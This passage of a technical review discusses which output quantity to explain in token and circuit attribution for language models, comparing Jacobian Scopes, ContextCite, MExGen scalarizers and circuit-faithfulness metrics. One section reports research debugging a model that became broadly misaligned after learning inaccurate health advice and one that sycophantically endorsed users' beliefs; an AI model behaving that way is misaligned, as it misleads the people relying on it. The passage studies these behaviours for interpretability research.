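| Entropy gradient | −0.420 | −0.197 | 0 |

Temperature Scope gives all three features the same score, including "uniform", which has no effect on the model's confidence.

Normalisation makes the interpretation more doubtful. Just before the logits, Llama models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length and then multiply each entry by a learned factor. Liu and colleagues measure the vector's length after this step. Without the learned factors, that length would be constant, so Temperature Scope would be zero for every token. An entropy neuron lowers confidence by turning the rescaled vector towards directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, which need not change the length.

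Liu and colleagues ran their main test on two sizes each of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, with between one and four billion parameters. They took 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, LAMBADA and IWSLT2017. LAMBADA consists of story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage. IWSLT2017 has German sentences with English translations, and the model predicts the last English token.

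The test deletes the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of the prompt's tokens by replacing their vectors with zeros. It measures how far the log-probability of the true next token falls and combines the three results into one score. The table omits the minus signs, so a larger number means the method found more influential tokens. Deleting random tokens gave scores between 0.18 and 0.42. The fourth column gives the better of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, both applied to the true token's logit.

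| Model | Dataset | Semantic | Better baseline | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | LAMBADA | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | IWSLT | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LAMBADA | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IWSLT | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | LAMBADA | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | IWSLT | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
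| Qwen2.5 3B | LAMBADA | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | IWSLT | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | LAMBADA | 1.64 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 3 1B | IWSLT | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | LAMBADA | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | IWSLT | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

The result is surprising because the test measures the true token's log-probability, and only the methods in the third and fourth columns are given that token. Fisher Scope still beat all of them in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. Its lead over the best of them was usually 0.02 or 0.03 and never more than 0.05. Most of the scores have a standard error of about 0.01, so the consistency across comparisons is better evidence than any single margin.

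Temperature Scope was less reliable. It had the largest leads, up to 0.16 on Qwen2.5, but it fell behind at least one target-specific method on three of the six translation tests. On Gemma 3 4B it did worse than every method except random deletion. Liu and colleagues claim that the Scopes match or exceed the baselines, and the only exception they mention is the tie between Fisher Scope and Integrated Gradients on Gemma 3 4B.

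They conclude that influence on the whole distribution is a better guide to causal importance than influence on one logit. The best support for this is the comparison between Fisher Scope and Semantic Scope, which differ only in the direction $v$. Fisher Scope was ahead in every row, by 0.01 to 0.14.

But Semantic Scope explains a raw logit, which gives credit to tokens that raise every logit equally. Liu and colleagues did not test the log-probability of the true token or a logit difference, and either might have closed the gap. Fisher Scope may even be a logit difference in disguise. If two tokens share nearly all of the probability, the Fisher matrix reduces to

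$$F \approx p_1 p_2 \, (w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^\top,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the tokens' unembedding rows. Its leading direction is then $w_1 - w_2$, the direction for the difference between the two logits. On such a prompt Fisher Scope automatically compares the favourite with the runner-up, so its success may partly reflect the benefit of a foil.

The deletion test may also give a high score for general damage to the prediction. Replacing a fifth of the prompt with empty vectors can disrupt the whole prediction, and a method that finds the tokens most needed to make sense of the sentence will then score well for almost any target.

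The Jacobian Scopes all score a token by the length of its gradient, so the scores have no sign. Semantic Scope doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the logit of "Paris", and Temperature Scope doesn't show whether a number sharpens or blurs a forecast. Taking the dot product of each token's vector with its gradient, instead of the gradient's length, would give the scores a sign without extra computation.

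## Generated passages longer than one token

The targets so far all describe a single prediction, but people usually want an explanation of a whole answer. If the model's logits are available, the usual target is the log-probability of the passage, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a passage of $n$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) calls this quantity the sequence log-probability and uses it as its attribution target.

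One backward pass from the sum scores every prompt token. For methods that are linear in the target, attributing each output token separately and adding the scores gives the same result. Other methods have to process the passage one position at a time. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), whose scores also use second derivatives, computes scores for each output token separately and adds them, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the passage.

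### One surprising token

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and supplies two sentences, one giving the date and one praising the bridge's looks. The model answers "The elegant bridge opened in 1932". The table shows invented probabilities for each word, with each word treated as one token.

| | Full prompt | Without the date sentence | Without the praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "elegant" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
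| "1932" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Each of the other four words | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −4.38 | −6.64 | −8.99 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.73 | −1.11 | −1.50 |

"Elegant" accounts for 89% of the sum at the full prompt. Removing the praise lowers the sum by 4.61, while removing the date sentence lowers it by only 2.25, so the praise ranks first even though the user asked for the date. This happens because a change in log-probability depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Without the praise, "elegant" becomes a hundred times less likely, although its probability falls by only two percentage points.

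Gradients would give even more weight to the adjective, because each token's log-probability gradient contains the factor $1 - p_t$, which is 0.98 for "elegant" and 0.05 for "1932".

Taking the mean doesn't help, because it divides both effects by six and leaves the ranking unchanged. An analyst who cares about the date should use the log-probability of "1932" alone as the target.

### Long and short passages

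Averaging matters when we compare passages of different lengths. Suppose another answer has 60 tokens, each with a probability of 0.90, and removing one document from its prompt lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1.

| | Six-token answer | Sixty-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −4.38 | −6.32 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.73 | −0.11 |
| Drop in the sum (praise or document removed) | 4.61 | 6.00 |
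| Drop in the mean | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The document matters more to the long answer than the praise does to the short one if we sum the effects over tokens, but much less if we average them. Summing adds up many slight effects, so an instruction about style can outweigh the source of a fact. Averaging dilutes the effect on a fact that appears once in a long answer.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, averaged the token log-probabilities to correct for length. They kept the logarithm because log-probabilities tend to respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in the input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images and text, exponentiates the mean in its deletion and insertion tests. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.48 for the short answer and 0.90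 for the long one.

### Scoring the old text or generating new text

To measure the effect of altering a prompt, an analyst can keep the original answer and recompute its probability under the altered prompt. This is called re-scoring and takes one forward pass. The analyst can also let the model write a new answer and compare the two texts.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses re-scoring. It replaces the prompt tokens under study with an end-of-sequence token, scores the same stored response before and after, and divides the change among the replaced tokens. To do this, it uses the slope between each internal value in one run and its counterpart in the other, rather than gradients, so the tokens' shares add up to the measured change. This avoids much of the problem with "1932", whose gradient is small at the full prompt even though removing the date sentence has a large effect.

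In one deletion test on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on ten tasks. The test may favour DeltaTrace because it scores the full stored response, including the reasoning, and DeltaTrace divides the log-probability of that same text. Liang and colleagues also checked how much of the known evidence appeared among the top-ranked tokens. On tasks that hide facts among distractors, DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of this evidence than FlashTrace, another method for long responses.

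Re-scoring keeps the earlier part of the answer in place, which can hide a source's influence. If the answer about the bridge mentioned 1932 again, the model could predict the second mention by copying the first, so the date sentence would get little credit for it. The same happens when a model states a result in its reasoning and repeats it as the final answer. If the analyst attributes only the final answer, the prompt may seem to have had little effect.

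Re-scoring also doesn't show what the model would have written instead. A large drop could mean that the model would give a different date, or the same date in other words. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) makes the related point that likelihood-based tests of attribution don't directly check whether the answer is correct.

Generating new text answers that question, but the measure is noisy. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) note that a small change to the prompt can make the model generate a very different response. A changed answer may therefore be weak evidence about the words that the analyst removed. As a control, *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes measuring how much the output changes under edits that preserve the prompt's meaning. If those edits change the output as much as the edit under study does, the analyst can't attribute the change to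 the content of that edit.

Picov and Goru avoid generating new text even when a closed model's logits are unavailable. They query the closed model once, then re-score its answer with a smaller open model. On 50 exam questions answered by GPT-4o mini, re-scoring with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model identified hand-labelled important words better than an earlier method that generated new text. Accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.56 on a measure where chance is 0.5, so it was still poor. The scores explain the Qwen model's probabilities rather than GPT-4o mini's, and the hand labels can't show which words GPT-4o mini used.

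### The targets in Captum and ContextCite

Software defaults often determine these choices. In Captum, the user can supply the passage to explain or let the model generate one. Generated passages are limited to 25 new tokens by default, according to the library's current documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*, so the explanation covers at most the first 25 tokens of the answer unless the user changes the limit.

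Captum's default target is the sum of the passage's log-probabilities. Most of its methods also return separate scores for each output token, but LIME and Kernel SHAP score only the passage as a whole. The current documentation for the language-model classes lists only log-probability and probability as targets, not the custom functions that Miglani and colleagues describe. *Inseq* (2023) presents a library that builds on Captum's attribution methods and skips generation when the user supplies the passage.

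ContextCite attributes an answer to the sentences of the documents in the prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the log-odds of the whole response as the target:

$$\ln \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}.$$

The method repeatedly removes a random set of sentences and re-scores the original response. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences remain, and the model's weights are the attribution scores. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences.

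Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose log-odds because a linear model can predict values outside the range from 0 to 1, which makes probability an awkward target. For most passages, however, log-odds and log-probability are almost the same. Even the six-word answer about the bridge has a probability of only 1.2%, so its log-odds is −4.37 and its log-probability is −4.38. The two differ noticeably only when the model gives the entire passage a high probability.

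ContextCite scores a sentence by how much it influenced the answer, whether or not it supports the answer. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim as a result, that sentence should score highly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution, as opposed to corroborative attribution, which means finding sources that support a statement.

### Turning text into a number

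Many commercial models return only text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues handle these models in their MExGen framework with scalarizers, functions that turn an output into a number. They compared one scalarizer that needs logits with five that need only text.

| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | mean log-probability of the original output, given the altered input |
| Sim | similarity of two vectors that represent the new and original outputs |
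| BERT | how well the words of the two outputs match, judged by vectors for each word in context |
| BART | mean log-probability that a second model gives the original output after reading the new one |
| SUMM | nearly the same as BART, with a summarisation model |
| Log NLI | log-odds that one output logically follows from the other |

Only Log Prob re-scores the original output under the explained model. The others need a new output for every altered input.

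Log NLI uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and the score depends on the direction of the implication. Suppose the new output is just "The bridge opened", without the date in the original answer. The original implies the new output with a probability of, say, 0.99, so the log-odds are 4.60, as if nothing had changed. The new output hardly implies the original, with a probability of perhaps 0.05. In their experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two probabilities, here 0.22, and converted it to log-odds, here −1.25.

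The comparison of the six scalarizers used 1,000 examples from each of two tasks. DistilBART, a summarisation model with 306 million parameters, summarised news articles from the XSUM dataset. Flan-T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, answered questions about paragraphs from SQuAD. The table gives the average rank correlation between attributions from Log Prob and those from each text-only scalarizer.

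| Compared with Log Prob | Summaries (XSUM) | Answers (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Log NLI | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| BART | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The text-only scalarizers agreed much better with one another, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.95 on summaries and from 0.77 to 0.89 on answers.

For summaries, the correlation for BART was only 0.43, even though the second model was the same DistilBART that the attribution explained. Log Prob and BART both average the log-probabilities of the original summary. They differ only in DistilBART's input, which is the altered article for Log Prob and the new summary for BART. The low correlation therefore suggests that generating new text changes the ranking more than the choice of similarity measure does. One likely reason is that the model always picked its most probable next token, so many small deletions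 would leave the output unchanged but still shift the log-probability slightly.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also removed the top-ranked parts of the input and measured the effect with different scalarizers. An attribution usually did best when the test used the same scalarizer as the attribution. Log Prob did well under all of them, so they recommend it when log-probabilities are available. When they aren't, the paper finds no clear winner, but BERT comes closest to Log Prob, with Sim about as good. The correlations support this advice for summaries, but on SQuAD the text-only scalarizers are almost tied.

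In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at one company, 57% thought BERT, the text-only measure, better explained how DistilBART had produced a summary, while 35% chose Log Prob. But the participants could judge only whether the highlighted phrases looked relevant, so the removal tests are better evidence of what the model relied on.

### Differences between two completions

An analyst can also compare two passages that the same model wrote for the same prompt. This extends the logit difference from a pair of tokens to a pair of completions. If $C$ shows a behaviour of interest and $C'$ does not, the target is

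$$L(C') - L(C),$$

where $L$ is the loss on a completion. If the loss is a sum over tokens, this equals $\ln P(C \mid x) - \ln P(C' \mid x)$.

Two OpenAI researchers, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used such pairs to look for the internal causes of bad behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Theirs typically has about two million. For feature $i$ at prompt token $t$, the score for one completion is

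$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the activation at that token, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature were set to its average value. A positive score means that the feature made the completion more likely.

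The method averages the scores over the prompt tokens, subtracts the average for $C'$ from the average for $C$, and then averages these differences over many pairs. The model reads the prompt before either completion, so the activations at the prompt tokens are the same for both, and the two scores can differ only through the gradient.

The pair therefore controls for the prompt and the model. A feature cancels out if it makes both completions more likely by the same amount, as a feature that keeps the text in English or on topic might. Any other distinction between the completions still affects the difference, so if the bad completions are usually angrier, features for anger will score highly too.

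The effect of completion length may not cancel either. Suppose a feature raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, and the two completions have 60 and 6 tokens. The feature's attribution is 6.0 − 0.6 = 5.4 if the loss is summed over tokens, even though the feature helps both completions equally per token, and zero if the loss is averaged. The post does not specify whether its loss is summed or averaged.

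Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned (35 pairs), and the other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't (148 pairs). For each model, they selected the 100 highest-scoring features, strengthened or suppressed each one while the model wrote new answers, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More of these features changed the behaviour than among the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

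The same feature ranked first in both cases. It is associated with provocative, extreme language, and strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. These tests are good evidence that the feature can cause both behaviours, but they don't show how much the pairing contributed, because the results were not compared with attributions from the bad completions alone.

The method needs prompts that sometimes produce the behaviour and sometimes don't. Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise using the model's own completions, since the aim is to find what caused them.

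### Several claims in one number

With all of these targets, each input gets one score for the whole passage, even if the passage makes several claims. Miglani and colleagues used a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, whose interests include "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". They computed Shapley values for each interest separately. The last column shows the sum of these values.

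| Part of the prompt | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dave" | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| "Palm Coast" | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| "FL" | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| "lawyer" | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| "His" | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

"Palm Coast" has the largest effect on both golfing and hiking, but the effects nearly cancel, and its sum is the closest to zero. An analyst who saw only the last column would conclude that the city hardly mattered, and could not tell that "lawyer" gets its high score almost entirely from golfing.

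Attributing smaller pieces of a response helps. ContextCite can score a single statement while keeping the earlier part of the response fixed, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated it one sentence at a time. But a sentence like the one about Dave's interests can still contain several claims. If a source makes one of them more likely and another less likely, a single score for the sentence can't show which claim the source supports.

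## Testing whether a finding depends on the target

Two attributions that explain different targets often rank the same inputs or components differently. This alone does not make a finding fragile, because the targets may be relevant to different questions. The scores may also be so noisy that the ranking would change even with a single target. Removing each feature and measuring the effect on several targets helps distinguish these cases. The effects in the four-token model are as follows.

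| Feature removed | Fall in Paris logit | Fall in log-probability of Paris | Fall in Paris minus Lyon | KL divergence from the full prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 2 | 0.566 | 0 | 0.328 |
| "capital" | 1 | 0.380 | 1 | 0.111 |
| "uniform" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"France" ranks above "capital" for the log-probability of Paris and below it for the Paris-minus-Lyon difference, and both rankings are correct. An analyst who claims that "France" matters most only needs to specify the output quantity. The attribution to "uniform" is harder to defend because it appears only for the raw logit, whose baseline is arbitrary.

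### A test in five steps

Suppose an analyst wants to claim that an attention head is among the ten most important for a task. The following procedure tests whether that claim depends on the target.

1. Before computing any scores, write down the target that matches the claim, along with the prompts, the attribution method and the number of top components to compare. Otherwise it is easy to try several targets and keep the one that favours the expected head.
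2. Repeat the attribution with other reasonable targets, such as a log-probability, a logit difference and KL divergence, and change nothing else. KL divergence needs a method that moves away from the original prompt, where its gradient is zero.
3. Compare the rankings by their rank correlation and by the overlap among the top components.
4. Go back to the first target and repeat the attribution with new random seeds, fresh prompts or paraphrases. Compare these rankings in the same two ways.
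5. Intervene on the components that the targets rank differently, and measure the effect on every target.

If the rankings in step 3 differ no more than those in step 4, there is no evidence that the target matters. If they differ more, the interventions in step 5 show what the disputed components do.

The analyst needs both measures in step 3. Most components of a large model have scores near zero, and their order is largely noise, so the rank correlation can be low even when two targets agree on the top ten. The overlap avoids this problem but has to be compared with chance. Two random lists of ten from the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small share 7% of their entries on average, while two random lists of five from a 12-token prompt share 42%. An overlap of 50% is therefore strong agreement for the heads but close to chance for the tokens.

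Noise also limits the correlation between two targets. If repeated runs with one target correlate at $r_1$ and repeated runs with the other correlate at $r_2$, two targets with identical underlying scores should correlate at only about $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. Nguyen measured a correlation of 0.57 between a logit and a log-probability. If repeated runs with each target correlated at 0.60, noise would explain nearly all of the disagreement, but if they correlated at 0.95, most of it would come from the targets. The formula assumes that errors in the two rankings are independent. Rankings computed from the same prompts share some of their noise, so it is better to use a different sample of prompts for each target.

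Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, measured sampling noise in circuit discovery. They scored the connections between a model's components on ten samples of the prompts, using the same method each time. In GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task, 9.1% of the connections with non-negligible scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. In a small Qwen2.5 model answering multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. An analyst who changes the target and sees a few per cent of the signs flip should first rule out sampling noise.

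Interventions on single components can also miss effects. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over the job of a head that a patch has disabled. In earlier work they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so only about 30% was visible. Step 5 should therefore include interventions on the disputed components as a group.

### Changing the ablation instead of the target

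Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, which means overwriting the activations of some components and measuring how the output changes. The details of the ablation can change the result even when the target stays the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into layers, attention heads or neurons;
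- whether to overwrite a component's output everywhere, for one later component only, or along a single path to the output;
- what to put in its place, such as zeros, noise, an average or the value from another prompt;
- which token positions to overwrite;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to overwrite the circuit or everything outside it.

Among seven earlier studies that they compared, no two had made the same six choices.

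Miller and colleagues then varied the ablation for three published circuits, including the one for indirect objects. They measured faithfulness, or how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's performance on a task, and found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation. They argue that the target matters too, but they kept each circuit's original target, so their experiments are evidence only about ablation.

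The indirect-object circuit shows how such differences arise. Its discoverers described it as a set of connections but tested it by overwriting whole components. That test keeps every connection between the circuit's components, including connections that aren't part of the circuit. If the model relies on any of these extra connections, the circuit will seem more complete than it is. Overwriting individual connections is a stricter test.

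The direction of a patch can matter as much as the target. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that works only if it receives the right signal from both A and B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect, because B is still wrong, but damaging A in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If a signal from either one is enough, the results are reversed. When a patch leaves the whole output unchanged, every target gives a score of zero, so switching the patch's direction can reveal a missing component that switching targets cannot.

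To isolate the effect of the target, an analyst therefore has to keep all six ablation choices fixed. Comparing two published circuits that differ in both target and ablation cannot separate their effects.

### Testing with the quantity used for training

An evaluation is circular if it rewards an attribution for optimising the quantity that the evaluation measures. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example in *Matryoshka Attribution* because they trained one attribution method with five different targets.

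Their method learns a score for each component. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components at their ordinary values, and moves the rest towards their values on a different prompt. It then adjusts the scores to improve a target computed from the output. Because $k$ varies during training, the method produces a single ranking from which an analyst can take circuits of any size.

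To evaluate the rankings, Arora and colleagues used a score called CPR from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a collection of tasks for comparing such methods. For a circuit of size $k$ with logit difference $L_k$, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

$$\frac{L_k - L_0}{L_{\text{full}} - L_0},$$

where $L_0$ is the logit difference with every component replaced and $L_{\text{full}}$ is that of the full model. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the components. Arora and colleagues added a second score, Compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the foil, averaged over circuit sizes in a way that gives small circuits more weight.

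The table gives the averages over ten tasks, which cover subject–verb agreement, arithmetic, science questions and indirect objects.

| Training target | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Soft accuracy | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| CMD | 0.96 | 0.52 |

Cross-entropy is the loss on the right answer, and soft accuracy is the logit difference mapped to the range from 0 to 1. The paper lists formulas for only the first three targets. KL divergence is presumably measured from the full model's output. CMD shares its name with another MIB score, the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so training on CMD presumably penalises a circuit for being either weaker or stronger than the model.

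Arora and colleagues conclude that the logit difference generally seems best on both scores. The table supports this only for CPR, where the logit difference came first on all ten tasks. Compactness hardly varied between targets, and soft accuracy had the highest average by 0.01.

The logit difference's lead in CPR is too large to be noise. In a separate experiment with three random seeds, the standard deviation of average CPR was 0.038, though some of the tasks and settings were different. Much of the lead comes from the science questions, where the logit difference scored 3.29 and the other targets scored between 1.00 and 1.17. Without that task, its lead over cross-entropy shrinks from 0.41 to about 0.22.

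But CPR is built from the logit difference, so training on the logit difference optimises the quantity that the test is based on. CPR also has no upper limit. A circuit that matched the model's logit difference at every size would score about 1.00, so a score of 1.67 means the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. Conmy and colleagues saw the same problem when they maximised the logit difference during pruning.

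If the aim is to reproduce the model, the KL score of 0.98 at the bottom of the table is close to ideal, though values above and below 1 could also average out to that score. CMD would reveal this because it measures the area between the curve and 1. That area can't be smaller than the gap between CPR and 1, so the circuits trained on the logit difference would have a CMD of at least 0.67, where 0 is perfect. For those trained on KL divergence, CMD could be as low as 0.02.

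On any one prompt, soft accuracy rises with the logit difference but levels off. Doubling a logit difference from 4 to 8 raises soft accuracy only from 0.982 to 0.9997, so training on it gives little reward for pushing the logit difference past the model's own preference. Losing that reward probably explains much of the drop in CPR from 1.67 to 1.19. Cross-entropy also levels off as the right answer becomes likely. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem with log-odds, which is not among the five training targets.

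The table doesn't compare the rankings themselves. The five targets may have led to much the same components or to very different ones that do about equally well on Compactness. Rank correlations and top-k overlaps would show which, and both can be computed from the trained scores.

Ablation choices can make an evaluation circular too. Arora and colleagues tried replacing the top $k$ components during training instead of the others. Each version did best on tests that intervened in the same direction, which they call unsurprising. In another experiment, they replaced activations with zeros instead of values from another prompt. Two gradient-based methods, AttnLRP and Expected Gradients, had nearly equal CPR on the benchmark's original tasks, but AttnLRP did much better with zeros. Both methods were still explaining the logit difference, so the change in their relative performance came from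 the ablation.

### Which target the test should measure

One way to make a test fair is to measure the quantity that the attribution explains. Nguyen therefore proposes that deletion tests remove only the features that were eligible for credit, keep everything else fixed and measure the change in the score that the attribution divided among those features. If the attribution explains a passage, the test should re-score the original passage instead of generating a new one. Under this rule, an accurate explanation of a logit doesn't fail merely because the logit and the probability behave differently.

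We can't use the rule to judge whether a target was worth explaining. In the four-token model, an attribution of the raw Paris logit passes the test even though it assigns credit to "uniform".

The alternative is to judge all attributions by one test, as Liu and colleagues did when they measured every method by the log-probability of the true next token. Researchers can then rank the methods, but the choice of test can favour some of them, as with CPR.

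The two approaches lead to the same test when all the methods explain the same target. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies this condition when it compares methods for scoring sparse-autoencoder features. Otherwise, a difference in targets could look like a difference in the methods' quality. The paper tests two kinds of classifier whose outputs are on different scales, so it treats scores as comparable only within each kind.

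To compare targets, the analyst instead keeps the method fixed, computes one attribution for each target, and tests each attribution under every target. The results form a grid. An attribution should do well when tested under its own target, so the cells that test it under other targets are more informative. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for their scalarizers, and the mean log-probability did well under all of the tests, which is a better reason to prefer a target than doing well on its own test. A grid for the Matryoshka rankings would need columns for at least CPR, CMD and KL divergence.

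### Should all the targets agree?

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between exploring a model to find a circuit and confirming that a proposed circuit is right. In both cases, they advise computing many metrics, which takes little extra compute once the forward pass is done, and recording the results in a table with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. When the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. For confirmation, they expect a nearly yes-or-no answer on which all metrics should agree.

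Preferring the logit difference makes most sense during exploration. In one patching experiment, GPT-2 medium completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps at around layer 15, and its probability jumps at around layer 17, where the logit difference increases only modestly. An analyst using rank or probability alone could conclude that a single layer is decisive when several contribute.

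A patch that merely damages the model can raise the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this for patches into a corrupted run, where the model strongly prefers the wrong answer. Suppose such a run gives the wrong answer, "John", a probability of 90% and the right answer, "Mary", 2%, with the rest split equally among 50,000 other tokens. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is −3.81. A patch that halves all the logits raises it to −1.90. If the clean run has a difference of +3.81, the patch seems to recover a quarter of the behaviour, but the probability of "Mary" has fallen from 2% to 0.2%. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the log-probability of each name, which reveals the error. In this case the log-probability of "Mary" is more trustworthy than the logit difference.

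The claim that metrics should agree during confirmation is true of a perfect circuit. If a circuit reproduces the model's whole output distribution on every prompt, every target that depends only on probabilities must have the same value for the circuit and the model. Real circuits are approximate, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can seem to recover the full logit difference. KL divergence can detect the mismatch, but it also responds to changes that the analyst doesn't care about.

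Nikankin and colleagues found that even two scores based on faithfulness conflicted. They tried a filter that keeps only connections whose scores have a consistent sign across ten samples of the prompts. The table compares the benchmark's standard procedure with the filtered version on the validation data. Higher is better for CPR and lower is better for CMD.

| Model and task | CPR, standard | CPR, filtered | CMD, standard | CMD, filtered |
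|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma 2 2B, indirect object | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 2 2B, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

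The filter improved CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four. This difference arises partly because the benchmark selects circuits differently for each metric. For CPR, it ranks connections by their signed scores, which favours helpful ones. For CMD, it ranks them by absolute value, which also includes harmful ones. The two metrics therefore describe different circuits, and the experiment does not show how one fixed circuit would perform on both. It does show that "better circuits" can mean stronger performance or a closer match to the model, and that a method can improve one while worsening the other.

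Metrics sometimes agree. On the Python documentation task, Conmy and colleagues found that their 98-connection circuit beat the 34-connection one on both logit difference and KL divergence. This agreement is informative because the two metrics measure different things. Agreement between CPR and Compactness would be weaker evidence, since both depend only on the logits of the right answer and the foil.
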